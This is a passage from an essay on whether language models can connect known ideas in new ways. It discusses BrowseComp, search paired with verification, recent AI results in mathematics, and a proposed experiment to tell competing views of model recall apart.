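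Sanderson makes a similar point with a thought experiment. A writer in a box receives a slip of paper with some text, predicts the next word, then loses her memory and receives the next slip. At the end someone shows her the essay her predictions produced, and she may well dislike it. Each prediction depends heavily on the text so far, and a valuable connection is inherently an unlikely continuation. Sanderson isn't sure what in a model's training would reward it for making such a connection.

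A search engine can take over the step from a description to a particular item. OpenAI's BrowseComp tests this with 1,266 questions that describe something indirectly and have a short answer. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers made the questions hard to solve but easy to check. They also confirmed that the models of the time couldn't solve them, including ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent. Those models' low scores are therefore partly a result of how the questions were selected.

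BrowseComp resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's inverse search task, in which a model had to name a person from details about them, but BrowseComp lets the model use the web. An agent can guess a candidate, look it up, compare it with the description and try again. If it succeeds, it has shown that it can search well and understand what it finds. It may never have recalled the item from its weights, even if the item was in its training data. In that case, searching made up for the model's failure to recall it.

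Making many attempts works best when something can check the answers. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a model that makes 5,000 independent attempts has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. A perfect checker will find it. A checker that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failures will also pass about 50 bad answers, and someone has to sort through them. Mathematics suits this method because a proof is usually easier to check than to find, but checking a medical hypothesis may require a clinical trial.

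### The record in mathematics

In 2026 Patel withdrew the factual claim behind his question. He told Sanderson that an AI had now made a discovery by connecting known ideas, and that he was "totally moving the goalpost" by asking for something harder. He had in mind OpenAI's announcement that its model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Patel said the model had written out its reasoning in ordinary language and used concepts mathematicians already knew.

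Sanderson's example is number 1196 on the list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The new idea was to combine a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one state to the next, with a function from the study of prime numbers. Sanderson says that a specialist who heard this idea would know how to continue. He describes such a result as a lightning bolt between two fields. In July, when mathematicians met for their international congress in Philadelphia, Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* reported that AI systems were finding connections between distant fields and, in a few cases, solving problems that people had been unable to solve for decades.

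These results refute the strongest version of the argument, that current models can't make new connections between things they know, but they don't show how common such connections are. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" and says that models are good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. In a public conversation in March, Tao and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed how AI helps with such neglected problems, especially when the answers are easy to verify. They said that frontier research still depends on human judgment and careful choice of goals.

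The results also don't show how a model arrived at its proof internally. A model working on primitive sets might have noticed an abstract similarity and recalled Markov chains from it, as Dyson recalled his nuclei. It might instead have checked a long list of standard techniques one by one, which needs only forward recall, from a technique's name to what it does. Or it might have drawn on a similar argument in an obscure paper. Quanta Magazine notes that in previous years AI seemed useful mainly for finding forgotten proofs, and the mathematician Igor Pak says that ChatGPT finds connections in the literature that Google Scholar can't. The finished proof could be the same in all three cases. The model's written reasoning may help to distinguish them, but earlier experiments showed that a model's explanation doesn't always reveal what led to its answer.

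A missing route can therefore make a result take more searching without making it impossible. If the right idea is one of 1,000 techniques, a model can try them all. If it needs two techniques together, there are about 500,000 pairs, and trying them all is expensive but may be worth it for a famous problem. With three, there are about 166 million combinations, and a system that can't tell in advance which are promising will soon run out of money. The gap could go unnoticed on problems that need one new connection but prevent a model from solving problems that need several at once.

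Some advances create something new instead of connecting things that already exist, which Sanderson compares to building a mountain. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange suggested studying equations through their symmetries. Évariste Galois developed the idea in papers that the academy of his day rejected. The idea took about a century in all to become modern group theory, which physicists later used to predict quarks. For most of that time, no test could have shown that a model pursuing the idea was on the right track. Byrnes's objection applies more directly here than Marblestone's, because the difficulty is forming a new concept and building on it.

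### What each view predicts

An experiment could separate the three views better than another famous theorem could. Suppose dax is an invented drug, fep an enzyme and glon a disease. A model's training text says once that "dax blocks fep" and, in a different document, that "glon depends on fep". When asked what might treat glon, the model has to get from glon to fep, which follows the order of the text, and then from fep back to dax.

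On Marblestone's view, a larger next-token model should still fail when it answers in one pass, and should succeed with written reasoning only if it has room to list the drugs it knows and check each one. Also training the model to fill in "dax" when it is hidden should help more than making the model larger. Researchers who find shared concepts inside transformers have more reason to expect improvement with size, because a better model might link both facts to the same representation of fep. On Lampinen and colleagues' account, both the current model and a larger one should fail when they rely on their weights alone, but recover sharply once a retrieval system puts the two documents in the context.

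For an enzyme from a science that is new to the model, however, Byrnes's linear algebra argument implies that retrieving the right pages should not be enough.

Sanderson expects most of the useful progress in mathematics over the next five years to come from filling in connections between existing fields. That is consistent with all three views, because search and checking can make up for much of the missing recall. Byrnes would find it much harder to explain how a model whose weights stayed fixed while it worked could produce a new theory that mathematicians adopted for its own sake. It would support Gwern's account if models that search in the background made more such discoveries than models that only answer prompts, using the same total compute.
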